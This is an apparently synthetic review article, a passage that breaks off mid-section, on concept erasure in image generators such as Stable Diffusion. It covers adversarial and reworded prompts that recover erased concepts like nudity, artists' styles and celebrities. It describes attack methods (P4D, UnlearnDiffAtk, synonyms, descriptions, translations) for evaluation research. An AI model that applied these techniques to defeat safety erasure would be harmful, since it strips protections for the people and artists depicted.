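# Adversarial prompts that recover concepts erased from image generators

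## How image generators are made to forget a concept

Concept erasure changes a trained image generator, or the procedure for running it, so that it no longer produces a chosen concept, such as nudity, an artist's style, a kind of object or a person's likeness. Most of the research concerns Stable Diffusion, a text-to-image generator whose code and weights (the numbers that training adjusts) have been public since 2022. It was trained on billions of captioned images from the web, including works by living artists and a lot of explicit material.

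Older ways of preventing unwanted images work poorly for a model whose code is public. The developers of Stable Diffusion shipped its first version with a filter that blocks unsafe images, but anyone who has the code can switch it off. Retraining on cleaned data takes a lot of computing time and leaves gaps. *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues, 2023) reports that training Stable Diffusion 2.0 on filtered images took 150,000 hours of graphics-processor time. On a set of 4,703 test prompts, a nudity detector flagged 417 images from version 2.0, compared with 796 from version 1.4. Erasure instead modifies the finished model, often in minutes. The generator is called the original model before erasure and the erased model afterward. Since 2023, researchers have shown that unusual inputs can bring erased concepts back. A text prompt that does this is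 called a recovery prompt.

### From a prompt to an image

A diffusion model makes images by removing noise. Stable Diffusion is a latent diffusion model, a design that Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues introduced in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (2021). Training the strongest diffusion models directly on pixels often took hundreds of GPU-days, so in this design the diffusion model works only on a compressed form of the image, called the latent. An encoder network learns to compress an image into this smaller array, and a decoder network learns to rebuild the image from it.

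In training, the software takes a captioned image, encodes it as a latent $z$ and mixes in random noise $\epsilon$. A timestep $t$ sets the amount of noise, and the result is the noisy latent $z_t$. A network known as the denoiser receives $z_t$, $t$ and the caption $c$, and predicts the noise. Training adjusts its weights $\theta$ to make this loss small:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{z,c,t,\epsilon}\left[\lVert \epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(z_t, c, t)\rVert_2^2\right]$$

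Here $\epsilon$ is the added noise and $\epsilon_\theta(z_t, c, t)$ is the model's prediction of it. The double bars and exponent denote the sum of squared differences between the two, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over images, captions, timesteps and draws of noise. No term in the loss is specific to churches or Van Gogh. The weights acquire information about how a church looks because it lowers the error on noisy pictures of churches, and nothing marks where in the network that information is stored.

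To make an image, the user types a prompt. The text encoder (CLIP in Stable Diffusion 1.4) turns the prompt into embeddings, one vector for each token, which is a word or a piece of a word. The program then generates the initial noise, a latent of random numbers determined by a seed. The denoiser predicts the noise in this latent, and the program subtracts part of it. These two steps repeat, often about 50 times, until the latent is clean. The decoder then turns the latent into pixels.

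The prompt reaches the denoiser through its cross-attention layers. In these layers, two matrices $W_k$ and $W_v$ turn each token's embedding $c_i$ into a key, $W_k c_i$, and a value, $W_v c_i$, while each position in the partly denoised image provides a query. The closer the match between query and key, the more the token's value contributes to that position. These matches form the attention map, which shows, for instance, which region of a picture corresponds to the word "church". The denoiser's other layers, including self-attention, process the image features and have no direct access to the text.

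A further device makes images follow their prompts more closely. Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, dropped the condition at random from some training examples, so that one network learned to predict noise both with a caption and without one. At each step of generation the program combines the two predictions:

$$\tilde{\epsilon}_\theta(z_t, c, t) = \epsilon_\theta(z_t, t) + \alpha\left[\epsilon_\theta(z_t, c, t) - \epsilon_\theta(z_t, t)\right]$$

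The term $\epsilon_\theta(z_t, t)$ is the prediction for an empty prompt, and the bracketed term is the difference the prompt makes. With the guidance scale $\alpha$ at 1, the formula gives the ordinary prediction for the prompt. Larger values, such as 7.5, push the image further toward the prompt. Several erasure methods amount to using this formula to push the image away from the prompt instead.

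### Fine-tuning the denoiser

Erased Stable Diffusion (ESD), the method of Gandikota and colleagues, builds the reversed push into the weights. It needs no images, only the concept's name $c$, and it uses two copies of the denoiser: a frozen one with the original weights $\theta^*$ and one whose weights $\theta$ will change. The changing copy produces a half-denoised latent for $c$. The frozen copy predicts the noise in it twice, with the name and with an empty prompt. Training then moves the changing copy's prediction toward a target:

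$$\epsilon_\theta(z_t, c, t) \leftarrow \epsilon_{\theta^*}(z_t, t) - \eta\left[\epsilon_{\theta^*}(z_t, c, t) - \epsilon_{\theta^*}(z_t, t)\right]$$

This is the guidance formula with $-\eta$ in place of $\alpha$. After 1,000 training steps, Van Gogh's name in a prompt steers the image away from his style. A larger $\eta$ erases more of the concept but does more damage to unrelated ones. In models with nudity erased, $\eta = 1$ removed 83% of nudity detections and lowered classification accuracy on unrelated objects by 7%, while $\eta = 10$ removed 92% and lowered accuracy by 34%.

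ESD comes in two variants. ESD-x changes only the cross-attention layers. It erases Van Gogh's style when the prompt names him and mostly preserves other painters' styles. ESD-u changes every layer except cross-attention. It weakens Van Gogh's style regardless of the prompt, and removes some of it from other artists' work too. Gandikota and colleagues recommend ESD-x for styles and ESD-u for nudity, which can appear in images whose prompts never mention it.

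Other methods give the model something to draw in the concept's place. In *Ablating Concepts in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, Kumari, Shechtman and colleagues (2023) overwrite a target with a broader "anchor" concept, for example Van Gogh's paintings with paintings in general. They generate 1,000 images from anchor prompts, add noise to them, and train the model until its prediction for a prompt with the target matches its prediction for the corresponding anchor prompt. This takes about five minutes per concept. They tried changing the cross-attention keys and values, the whole denoiser, or only the target's text embedding. Changing only the embedding worked when the target's name was spelled correctly but often failed when it was slightly misspelled.

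*Selective Amnesia* (Heng and Soh, 2023) also trains the denoiser to draw a substitute, using a loss from continual learning, the study of how networks can learn new tasks without losing old ones. One term trains the model to draw the substitute when the prompt names the concept. A second penalizes changes to the weights that matter most to the model's output, and a rehearsal term trains on the original model's own images of other things. Heng and Soh use a substitute because, when they tried to reduce the model's fit to the unwanted images directly, a small test model kept drawing the digit they wanted removed and got worse at the other digits.

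*Forget-Me-Not* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) trains the generator on a few pictures of the concept to shrink the attention map values at the positions of the concept's tokens, so that the concept's name contributes little to the image. For some concepts, this takes 35 steps, or about 30 seconds.

### Editing the route from text to image

Unified Concept Editing (UCE) does without training steps altogether. Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues (2023), in *Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models*, replace each of the matrices $W_k$ and $W_v$ with a new matrix $W$ that minimizes

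$$\sum_{c_i \in E} \lVert W c_i - v_i^* \rVert_2^2 + \sum_{c_j \in P} \lVert W c_j - W^{\text{old}} c_j \rVert_2^2$$

$E$ is the list of concepts to edit and $P$ the list to preserve. To erase a style, the method sets the target $v_i^*$ to the old matrix's output for a generic word such as "art". The first sum therefore maps the artist's name to the old output for "art", and the second keeps the outputs for the preserved names where they were. This is a least-squares problem, so a single formula gives the best $W$ (a "closed-form" solution), and the edit takes under a minute. The method can erase about 100 artists at once. At 500, the match between prompts and images fell sharply and image quality collapsed.

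*Defensive Unlearning with Adversarial Training for Robust Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (2024) introduced AdvUnlearn, which retrains the text encoder and leaves the denoiser unchanged. Training alternates between searching for prompts that still recover the erased concept and updating the encoder so that those prompts stop working. This alone lowers the quality of ordinary images, so the method adds a training term that protects images generated from a set of harmless prompts. Retraining the encoder made the model harder to attack than retraining the denoiser did, and the same encoder can be used in several diffusion models.

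### Steering at run time

The remaining methods don't change the model's weights. A negative prompt replaces the empty prompt in the guidance formula with the unwanted concept, so each step moves toward the user's prompt and away from the concept. *Safe Latent Diffusion* (SLD), by Schramowski, Brack and colleagues (2022), adds a third prediction to the formula, based on a written description of inappropriate content, and subtracts the direction it gives. SLD applies the subtraction only to elements of the latent where the user's prompt pushes toward that content, and can start it after a few steps to preserve the overall composition.

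SLD needs no separate classifier because it relies on what Schramowski and colleagues call "the model's already acquired knowledge of inappropriateness". The method therefore uses the original model's ability to draw the concept, and anyone who runs the weights without the extra term is running the original model.

Later work has applied the same ideas to newer generators. *FlowErase-OPD* (2026) describes an ESD loss for flow-matching models, which predict a velocity instead of noise. *Concept Removal for Frontier Image Generative Models* (2026) still uses UCE as a baseline.

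### What the early papers claimed and how they tested it

The ESD paper makes the strongest claims. Its abstract describes the removal as permanent and states that the method "cannot be circumvented even if a user has access to model weights". Its introduction concludes that the weights are safe to distribute. On the project page, Gandikota and colleagues are slightly more cautious, calling the method "not easy to circumvent because it modifies weights". They were comparing it with filters and run-time guidance, which a user can delete from the code. Changing the weights is an improvement against such a user, but it doesn't establish that no input will produce the concept.

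Kumari and colleagues did not take that step. They warned that a distant prompt might still produce an overwritten concept. For example, after they overwrote Van Gogh's style, the title of one of his famous paintings still produced the painting. They also could not rule out that someone without access to the weights might find a working prompt by repeated optimization.

Most of the evidence in these papers came from prompts that name the concept. For artistic styles, Gandikota and colleagues wrote 40 prompts per artist, each naming the artist, and asked 13 people to rate from 1 to 5 how confident they were that an image was by the same artist as five real works. The average rating was 3.21 for the original model's imitations and 1.12 for ESD-x's images. For objects, they generated 500 images per class from a prompt with the class name and had an image classifier label them. Average accuracy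 on the erased class fell from 78.2% to 12.6%. It fell less for churches, from 73.8% to 54.2%, while for parachutes it fell from 98.0% to 23.8%. In some of these images, the model removed only a distinctive detail, such as the cross on a church, and still drew the building. Heng and Soh tested the erasure of two celebrities on 50 prompts containing their names. The average probability that a face detector assigned to the erased person fell from 0.61 to 0.08 for one and from 0.74 to 0.08 for the other.

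In *Circumventing Concept Erasure Methods For Text-to-Image Generative Models*, Pham, Marshall and colleagues (2023) later ran the same kind of object test on seven erasure methods. The table gives the percentage of images in which the classifier recognized the erased object when the prompt named it.

| Method | What it changes | Church | Parachute | Average of ten classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
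| None (Stable Diffusion 1.4) | Nothing | 79.6 | 96.2 | 77.9 |
| ESD | Denoiser | 0.8 | 0.0 | 0.2 |
| Ablating Concepts | Denoiser | 0.4 | 0.0 | 0.04 |
| Forget-Me-Not | Denoiser | 0.0 | 2.0 | 3.9 |
| Selective Amnesia | Denoiser | 56.2 | 22.6 | 10.6 |
| UCE | Cross-attention keys and values | 10.0 | 1.6 | 2.9 |
| Negative prompt | Guidance at run time | 25.4 | 32.8 | 28.6 |
| SLD (medium strength) | Guidance at run time | 20.6 | 52.8 | 23.0 |

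On this test, most of the methods that change weights appear to work very well, and better than run-time guidance. The ESD row also differs greatly from the results in ESD's own paper, where churches still appeared in more than half the images. Each score describes one particular erased model, and another model made with the same method can do much better or worse.

I2P was the main test that went beyond naming the erased concept. It is the set of 4,703 prompts used for the nudity counts for Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 2.0. Schramowski and colleagues collected the prompts from real users, and many contain no explicit word. ESD-u cut the number of images with detected nudity from 796 to 134. Selective Amnesia did less well, and Heng and Soh attributed the failures mostly to prompts that mentioned artistic styles or figures associated with nudity without naming it. However, I2P is a fixed list,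 and the users did not write their prompts to defeat an erased model.

The training objectives are similarly limited because most of them directly correct the model's predictions only for selected inputs. ESD uses the concept's name, Ablating Concepts uses a set of prompts that include the name, and UCE uses a list of embeddings. Predictions for other inputs change only as a side effect. AdvUnlearn is the exception because it searches for adversarial prompts during training, but it can train only against the prompts it finds.

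The early papers also disagreed on what forgetting means. Zhang and colleagues define it as "the disentanglement of concept prompts and visual contents", a standard that a model could meet while its denoiser could still draw the concept. Yet they reject the cruder method of deleting the embedding of the concept's token, concluding that it forgets nothing because a newly learned embedding can recover the concept. By that stricter standard, a prompt containing the word "church" is a weak test, because the score would drop just as far whether the denoiser had lost the ability to draw churches or only the link from the word to them.

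## Setting up the test: attacker access, detectors and baselines

Prompts that name the erased concept are a weak test, so evaluators also attack erased models with other inputs. How often these attacks succeed depends on the erased model and on what the evaluator lets the attacker use, which prompts and detectors the test uses, and how many attempts it allows.

### What the attacker can use

Image generators reach the public in two main ways. Some companies run a hosted service, keeping the model on their own servers and returning images to users. Others publish the weights for anyone to download, as happened with Stable Diffusion. The table matches each resource an attack may need with these situations.

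| What the attacker uses | Where an attacker has it |
|---|---|
| Text prompts and the resulting images | Any hosted service or downloadable model |
| The text encoder | Downloadable models, and hosted services built on a public encoder such as CLIP |
| Embeddings fed in directly, without words | Downloadable models, and services that accept custom embeddings |
| The initial noise or latent | Downloadable models, and some image-editing tools |
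| The erased model's weights and gradients | Downloadable models |
| The original model | Stable Diffusion, but not a model whose developer released only the erased version |
| Example images of the concept | Almost everywhere, through an image search |

A white-box attack uses the erased model's weights and its gradients, which measure how a small change in the input would change the output. A black-box attack uses at most the erased model's outputs. Pham and colleagues assume a white-box attacker who also knows the erasure method, can find example images and has a fair amount of computing power. Their only restriction is that the attacker may not change the weights. Anyone could bring a concept back by fine-tuning the model on enough pictures of it, so doing that would be weak evidence of what the erasure had left behind.

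This attacker is realistic for a model that anyone can download. For a hosted service, a white-box test measures the worst case for the model and leaves out the filters around it. *Distilling Adversarial Prompts from Safety Benchmarks* (2023) reports that the prompt filter of Midjourney, a commercial image service, would have blocked 34% of the prompts in I2P, the set of user prompts described earlier. Filters can also act on the finished image. *VisualErase* (2026), which introduces an erasure method, reports asking a hosted service in September 2026 to make a celebrity in a photograph unrecognizable. The service's output check rejected the first request, and its input check rejected a reworded one.

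The label "black-box" can cover very different levels of access. *EraseFlow* (2025) applies it to Ring-A-Bell and MMA-Diffusion, two attacks that can search for prompts in CLIP's text space without using the denoiser. *TEA* (2026) tests both attacks in black-box and white-box versions. In one black-box test in *M-ErasureBench* (Weng, Liao and colleagues, 2025), the attacker learns an embedding on the original model and then uses it in the erased one. The attacker doesn't need access to the erased model's weights, but does need a way to input an embedding, which an ordinary text box doesn't provide.

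Gradient-based attacks also differ in what they need besides gradients. P4D searches for recovery prompts by comparing the erased model's predictions with the original's, so it needs both models. UnlearnDiffAtk runs a similar search but uses an image of the erased concept instead of the original model.

### Which prompts to start from

For nudity and other harmful content, most evaluators start with I2P. To build it, Schramowski and colleagues chose 26 keywords covering seven categories: hate, harassment, violence, self-harm, sexual content, shocking images and illegal activity. For each keyword, they collected up to 250 prompts from Lexica, a search site for images that users had made with Stable Diffusion. Lexica matches search terms to the images rather than to the text of the prompts, which helps explain why an automatic toxicity scorer rated only 1.5% of the prompts as toxic. Each prompt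 comes with the user's seed and guidance scale.

Many of these prompts seldom produce harmful images, even on the original model. When Schramowski and colleagues generated ten images per prompt, their detectors flagged 39% of the images. *Six-CD* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2024) defines the effectiveness of a prompt as $n/N$, where $N$ is the number of images generated from different seeds and $n$ is the number in which a detector finds the concept. Most I2P prompts have low effectiveness, especially those for nudity. If a prompt has an effectiveness of 1/5, a model with no erasure will pass a one-image test on it four times out of five.

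*Six-CD* includes subsets of prompts that worked on the original model at least four times out of five. Erasure methods' scores on these subsets had a correlation of about 0.98 with their scores on the full sets. Including less reliable prompts may therefore do little harm to a comparison between methods, but it makes the absolute failure rate look low.

Objects can have the same problem. In Pham and colleagues' object test, the classifier recognized a cassette player in only 6.4% of the original model's images, so ESD's score of 0.2% is weak evidence of erasure. The original model scored 96.2% for parachutes, so a fall to zero there is much stronger evidence.

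Chin, Jiang and colleagues (2024) filtered out weak prompts in *Prompting4Debugging*, the paper that introduced P4D. They generated three images per prompt with each model and called the prompt unsafe if a detector flagged any of them. They kept only prompts that were unsafe on the original model and safe on the erased one. A clean image from the erased model is no evidence of erasure if the original model doesn't draw the concept either, and a prompt that already makes the erased model draw it has defeated the erasure without the attack. The filter left 361 of 854 nudity prompts for ESD and 204 for SLD at its strongest setting.

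After filtering, the failure rate starts at zero, which makes the attack's contribution easier to see. However, filtering gives each erased model its own set of prompts, so P4D's results for ESD and SLD come from different tests. Three clean images also don't prove that a prompt is harmless. An erased model that draws the concept in 20% of its images for a prompt still has a 51% chance ($0.8^3$) of producing three clean ones in a row.

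### What the detectors miss and what they invent

A test can involve thousands of images, so evaluators usually use software to judge them. NudeNet, the usual detector for nudity, detects exposed body parts and gives each detection a confidence score. The evaluator decides which body parts count and how high the score must be, and these settings greatly change the results. For the original Stable Diffusion 1.4 on the 4,703 I2P prompts, *SafeDiffusion-R1* (2026) reports 646 detections with a threshold of 0.6. *Co-occurring Associated REtained concepts in Diffusion Unlearning* (2026) reports 209 with a threshold of 0.75, and the ESD paper reports 796.

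Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Machine Unlearning in Image Generation Models*, tested common detectors on a curated set of images. On pictures generated by Stable Diffusion, 99.58% of NudeNet's positive results were correct, but it found only 56.86% of the nude images. Q16, a classifier for harmful images of all kinds, found 5.78% of them. Q16 also raises false alarms on other content. Schramowski and colleagues used it together with NudeNet, and estimated that Q16's false positive rate was about equal to the 9% of images the two detectors still flagged under the strongest version of SLD.

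The standard detector for objects is ResNet-50, a network trained to sort photographs into the 1,000 ImageNet categories. Liu and colleagues found that it recognized 75.80% of generated churches and 70.20% of generated parachutes, with almost no false positives. But in a test by Pham and colleagues, the same type of classifier recognized parachutes in 96.2% of the original model's images. The share it misses depends on the images, so evaluators can't correct their scores with a fixed factor.

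Style is harder to define. Zhang, Jia and colleagues (2023), who introduced UnlearnDiffAtk in *To Generate or Not?*, trained a classifier on the WikiArt collection of paintings to choose among 129 styles. Their attack on ESD succeeded 32% of the time when Van Gogh had to be the classifier's first choice, and 76% when he only had to be among its top three. Liu and colleagues found that a style classifier of this kind did well on WikiArt paintings but missed many Van Gogh-style images from other sources, including generated ones.

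Detectors give more false positives on strange images, which attacks often produce. Chin and colleagues had people check every image that their detectors flagged. Their French horn classifier scored 100% on a standard set of real photographs, but 96.15% of its detections were wrong on images made from random tokens, compared with 11.18% on images from one version of P4D. *VisualErase* reports similar errors. A celebrity detector counted eight images from the paper's erased model as successful attacks, but none resembled the person. An ImageNet classifier often labeled fishing scenes and generic fish as tench, one of the erased concepts.

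Their nudity results show how much the choice of judge can matter. They replaced NudeNet alone with a stricter rule that combined it with a vision-language model and required clearly recognizable explicit anatomy. For ESD under UnlearnDiffAtk, the success rate fell from 76.1% to 5.6%. NudeNet had wrongly flagged blurred areas, clothed people, armor and puppets, but these mistakes don't account for the whole difference. The stricter rule also excludes some images that NudeNet's categories include, such as bare male chests, so the two ESD figures partly measure different concepts. The stricter rule lowered the original model's score on the same test from 100% to 39.8%, and it missed 4 of the 19 positive images in the set used to choose its thresholds.

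*Example-Based Spatial Guidance for Training-Free Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (2026) points out that a detector's score can also be low because the model's images have collapsed into meaningless shapes, so a separate check is needed that the images still fit the prompt. If a detector helps train the erased model, the model may learn to avoid triggering that detector without losing the concept. *Weeding Out Bad Seeds* (2026) therefore reports its main results using a different detector from the one that guided training.

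### What counts as a success

"Attack success rate" is the share of prompts or images in which a detector finds the erased concept, and papers calculate it differently. Suppose a prompt produces a church in one of three images. Pham and colleagues, who count images, would record 33%. Chin and colleagues, who count a prompt as a success if any of its three images shows the concept, would record 100%. *TEA* runs I2P with one image per prompt, using the supplied seed. *Enabling Preference-driven Unlearning in Few-step Distilled Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026) instead reports a "defense success rate", the percentage by which detections fall relative to the original model.

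Papers also differ on whether to count prompts that succeed before any attack. Chin and colleagues remove them, while Zhang and colleagues include them in UnlearnDiffAtk's success rate. In Zhang and colleagues' results for Van Gogh's style, based on 50 prompts and the classifier's first choice, the rate against UCE was 62% without an attack and 94% with UnlearnDiffAtk. Against ESD, it rose from 2% to 32%. The final rates differ mostly because many more prompts succeeded against UCE before the attack. The attack itself added a similar number of successes against each method, but these were 16 of the 19 prompts that UCE had blocked and 15 of the 49 that ESD had blocked.

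An attack's success rate has to be compared with the rate without an attack in the same test, because that baseline can vary widely even for one erasure method. On plain prompts naming the object, ESD's average rate was 0.2% in the test by Pham and colleagues. In *M-ErasureBench*, which used other objects and a different detector, the rate was 26.5% for ESD and 96.1% for the original model. An attack that reached 30% would therefore raise ESD's rate by 29.8 percentage points in the first test but only 3.5 in the second.

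### Retries and random baselines

The same prompt can fail with one seed and succeed with the next. If each try has a probability $p$ of producing the concept and the tries are independent, the probability of at least one success in $n$ tries is

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

If each try succeeds with probability $p = 0.05$, 40 tries succeed at least once 87% of the time. Even with $p = 0.01$, the figure is 33%. Someone who has downloaded a model can generate 40 images and keep the best, so the 40-try rate may describe the real risk. But comparing an attack that had 40 tries with a baseline that had one is misleading.

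The formula also assumes that every prompt has the same chance of success, but real prompts differ. If 5% of prompts always work and the rest never do, 40 tries per prompt will succeed on only 5% of prompts. *Weeding Out Bad Seeds* tested ESD on 200 nudity prompts and found 9 failures with one seed per prompt, and 212 failures among 4,000 images with 20 seeds per prompt. The failure rate per image hardly changed (4.5% and 5.3%), but the 212 failures could have come from as few as 11 prompts or from all 200. If every image had the same, independent chance of failure, about two thirds of the prompts would have failed at least once.

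An attack therefore needs a baseline that benefits similarly from chance. In the appendix to the UnlearnDiffAtk paper, Zhang and colleagues compared their attack and P4D with adding random text to the prompt. They tested an ESD model with nudity erased, and the rates correspond to the following numbers of prompts out of 142.

| Input to the erased model | Success rate | Successful prompts |
|---|---|---|
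| Original prompt, no attack | 20.42% | 29 |
| Random text added | 57.75% | 82 |
| P4D | 69.71% | 99 |
| UnlearnDiffAtk | 76.05% | 108 |

UnlearnDiffAtk raised the success rate from 20% to 76%, a gain of 55.6 percentage points, while random text raised it by 37.3 points. About two thirds of the gain therefore required no optimization. The search still helped, since it succeeded on 26 more prompts than random text did. Zhang and colleagues gave the random baseline 40 steps, the same number that their attack uses. They don't say how they counted the baseline's successes, but a prompt probably counted if any of its random additions worked.

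They also tried changing only the seed, and reported a success rate of 14.01%. This looks worse than making no attack at all, but the number measures something else. For each prompt $i$, they divided the number of successful tries $s_i$ by the number of tries $k$, and then averaged over the $N$ prompts:

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{s_i}{k}$$

The result is the average chance of success per try, not the share of prompts that succeeded at least once. If every prompt had a 14% chance on each of 40 independent tries, more than 99% of prompts would succeed at least once. If the successes came from a few prompts that worked every time, the share would be about 14%. The true share could be anywhere between these two figures, so the average can't be ranked against the rates in the table. The average may be lower than the no-attack rate because the no-attack test used the seeds supplied with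 I2P. Those seeds had produced the images that matched the searches for harmful content, so they were probably more likely than average to succeed.

Random text did much worse in the experiments by Chin and colleagues. On their filtered nudity prompts for ESD, inserting random tokens succeeded 14.13% of the time, while the matching version of P4D reached 47.19%. For cars, the figures were 22.71% and 34.87%. Filtering explains part of the contrast with the UnlearnDiffAtk appendix, since it removed the prompts that already worked. The number of attempts probably explains some of the rest. Chin and colleagues drew the random tokens without further search, whereas P4D ran for 3,000 steps, checked its prompt every 50 steps and kept the one, out of 60 candidates, whose image came closest to the original model's.

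They also reran each successful P4D prompt with ten new seeds to check whether its success had depended on a lucky seed. Against ESD, the prompts worked on more than seven of the ten seeds on average, and against the strongest version of SLD, on more than nine. Most of these prompts were therefore a fairly reliable way around the erasure.

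## Ordinary wording: paraphrases, synonyms and translations

The easiest way to attack an erased model is to describe the concept without using the name that the erasure targeted. The attacker needs only a text box, and the prompts read as ordinary sentences, unlike many of those that software finds by optimization.

### Why another wording can work

*A Comprehensive Survey on Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Kim and Qi, 2025) writes the typical objective of methods that change weights using a single embedding, taken from the concept's name. A synonym, description, misspelling or foreign word gives the denoiser a different embedding, which this objective does not include.

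In UCE, the method that edits the cross-attention matrices with a formula, the algebra shows how far the edit spreads. Suppose it erases one concept with embedding $c$ and target output $v^*$. Solving its least-squares problem gives the change for any other embedding $c'$:

$$Wc' - W^{\text{old}}c' = \left(c^\top M^{-1} c'\right)\left(v^* - W^{\text{old}}c\right)$$

Here $M$ is the sum of $xx^\top$ over every embedding $x$ that the method erases or preserves. The first bracket is a number that measures how much $c'$ overlaps with $c$, giving less weight to directions that feature heavily in the preserved concepts. The second is the change UCE is meant to make for the erased name. The new wording changes along with the name if the first bracket is near 1, and works as it did before if it is near 0.

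Similarity between embeddings doesn't always match similarity in meaning. In *CRCE*, Xue, Moroshko and colleagues (2025) measured distances between CLIP text embeddings and found "dog" closer to "cat" (0.419) and "pig" (0.466) than to "guide dog" (0.539). An erasure that spread evenly outward from "dog" would therefore affect images of cats before images of guide dogs.

The original model can also draw a concept from many different embeddings. Pham, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *Unlearn in Context*, added random noise to the embedding of a prompt for a photo of a church. Without noise, a classifier ranked "church" first for 86% of the images. This fell to 75% at a noise ratio of 0.3, 38% at 0.5 and 1% at 0.8. An erasure that changes the output for only one of these embeddings could leave the model able to draw a church from others nearby.

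### Mario without his name

Pham, Truong and colleagues also tested models from which they had erased Mario, the video game character. Some prompts named him. Another left out his name but described his build, face and clothes, and mentioned his fictional home and the company that makes his games. They generated images from this description with 200 seeds. A vision-language model compared each image with a picture of Mario and rated the resemblance from 0 to 4, and the researchers rescaled the ratings to 0–100.

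They ran the test on ESD, UCE and three newer methods (AP, AGE and ACE). They then repeated it after adding their own technique, Diversified Unlearning, which trains on the concept in many contexts instead of on its name alone. The table gives the average resemblance scores.

| Method | Named | Described | Named, with Diversified Unlearning | Described, with Diversified Unlearning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
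| UCE | 9.63 | 77.25 | 8.38 | 84.63 |
| ESD | 9.75 | 48.50 | 0.50 | 59.13 |
| AP | 6.13 | 38.13 | 3.25 | 33.75 |
| AGE | 7.38 | 15.38 | 3.88 | 9.38 |
| ACE | 0.00 | 1.38 | 0.00 | 5.25 |

The description worked far better than the name against UCE, ESD and AP but barely worked against ACE, so this kind of recovery isn't inevitable. ACE also kept other characters, such as Batman and Mickey Mouse, more recognizable than ESD did, so its resistance wasn't simply due to general damage to the model.

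These scores measure resemblance, so they don't show how often the concept was recovered. A rating of 2 out of 4, or 50 after rescaling, means an ambiguous resemblance. ESD's 48.50 could come from clear Marios in about half the images or from vaguely similar figures in nearly all of them. The comparison also uses only one description and has no score for the original model.

Diversified Unlearning lowered every nonzero score for prompts with the name, but raised the scores for the description in three of the five methods, probably because its training examples still depend on the name. For ESD and ACE, it adds contexts to prompts that contain "Mario". For UCE, it blends other phrases into the name's embedding with a weight of only 0.1%.

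Wording also matters when the object's name stays in the prompt. Pham, Truong and colleagues erased five objects at once, including churches and parachutes, and counted an erasure as successful if the object was missing from a classifier's top five guesses. ESD trained on plain prompts succeeded on 93.4% of images when tested with plain prompts, but on 64.4% when the prompts placed the object in a scene. After diversified training, which used prompts with scenes, it succeeded on 69.2% of images with plain prompts and 86.4% with scenes.

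### Synonyms, descriptions and narrower terms

Amara, Humayun and colleagues ran a broader test of rewording in *Erasing More Than Intended?* (2025). They erased ten objects and 15 artists' styles, one at a time, and prompted each model with the erased name, with synonyms or paraphrases, and with neighbors, which are similar concepts that the model should have kept. When they erased "cat", for example, "kitten" was a synonym and "tiger" a neighbor. They used more than ten prompts per concept and generated ten images per prompt. The table shows how often CLIP, the classifier, recognized the concept. Successful erasure gives low numbers for names and rewordings and high numbers for neighbors.

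| Model | Objects: name | Objects: reworded | Objects: neighbors | Artists: name | Artists: reworded | Artists: neighbors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 86.5 | 90.2 | 85.0 | 72.3 | 80.7 | 69.0 |
| ESD | 24.5 | 50.5 | 65.9 | 15.1 | 61.9 | 40.3 |
| UCE | 41.8 | 68.3 | 82.7 | 21.1 | 52.2 | 61.0 |
| MACE | 15.6 | 37.7 | 66.4 | 20.2 | 36.7 | 49.2 |
| AdvUnlearn | 8.7 | 39.1 | 64.3 | 14.5 | 37.4 | 27.4 |
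| Receler | 8.1 | 20.0 | 65.4 | 8.7 | 45.3 | 22.8 |

MACE combines formula-based edits with small add-on modules, and Receler trains such modules against adversarial prompts. All five methods did worse on reworded prompts than on prompts that named the concept. The gap was largest for ESD on artists, where rewording raised the rate from 15.1% to 61.9%.

The size of the gap depends on the test. *Semantic Surgery* (2025) used a different detector and ChatGPT-written paraphrases for ten object classes. It reports a rate of 13.8% for MACE, compared with 37.7% in the table. Its own method, which removes the concept from the prompt's embedding before generation, scored 2.0%.

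*EMMA* (Wei, Nakashima and Garcia, 2025) extended the comparison to 206 concepts: objects, celebrities, art styles, logos and categories of harmful content. For each concept, the researchers used ChatGPT to write ten synonyms or nicknames, five short descriptions and five long ones, and had people check that the prompts made sense. Most of the five erasure methods they tested worked well when the prompt named the concept and noticeably worse when it didn't.

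A description can also fail because the original model doesn't understand it. Xue and colleagues tested indirect descriptions of 20 objects, 15 fictional characters and 15 celebrities. For objects, the original model did slightly better with these descriptions than with the names (91.6% against 83.3%). For characters, its rate fell from 88.3% to 30.1%, and for celebrities from 90.9% to 17.9%. ESD's rates with the descriptions were 39.9% for objects and 7.7% for characters. The gap between those two figures overstates how much better ESD erased characters, because the original model also did much worse on characters than on objects when given descriptions.

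Fuchi and Takagi (2025), in *Erasing with Precision*, have GPT-4o write prompts that are related to a concept but don't name it, then keep only those that make the original model produce the concept. Across 11 erasure methods and 18 concepts, they found cases in which these prompts brought back the erased concept.

The erasure of a broad class is especially easy to get around with narrower terms. In *Side Effects of Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*, Saha, Saha and colleagues (2025) sorted 79 everyday objects into 11 classes, such as vehicles, food and kitchen items. They erased each class by its name and then prompted for its members, such as "car", alone or with a size, color or material. The original model drew a recognizable vehicle in 95.7% of images. After "vehicle" was erased, the rate was still between 91.6% and 95.4%, depending on which of six methods was used. Erasure had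 one of its largest effects on kitchen items, where the rate fell from 94.5% to between 58.9% and 66.1%.

AdvUnlearn, which trains against adversarial prompts, did no better than the others here, with 93.2% for vehicles. Saha and colleagues also erased individual objects, and adding a size, color or material to the erased name brought the object back in roughly a quarter to a third of images, depending on the method. For instance, models that no longer drew a bird on request could still draw a red bird.

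### Other languages

A text encoder trained mostly on English captions also learns some words from other languages, so translating a prompt is another way to avoid the erased name. In *Holistic Unlearning Benchmark*, Moon, Lee and colleagues (2024) tested this on seven erasure methods. They had a language model translate 1,000 English prompts for each of 33 concepts into Spanish, French, German, Italian and Portuguese.

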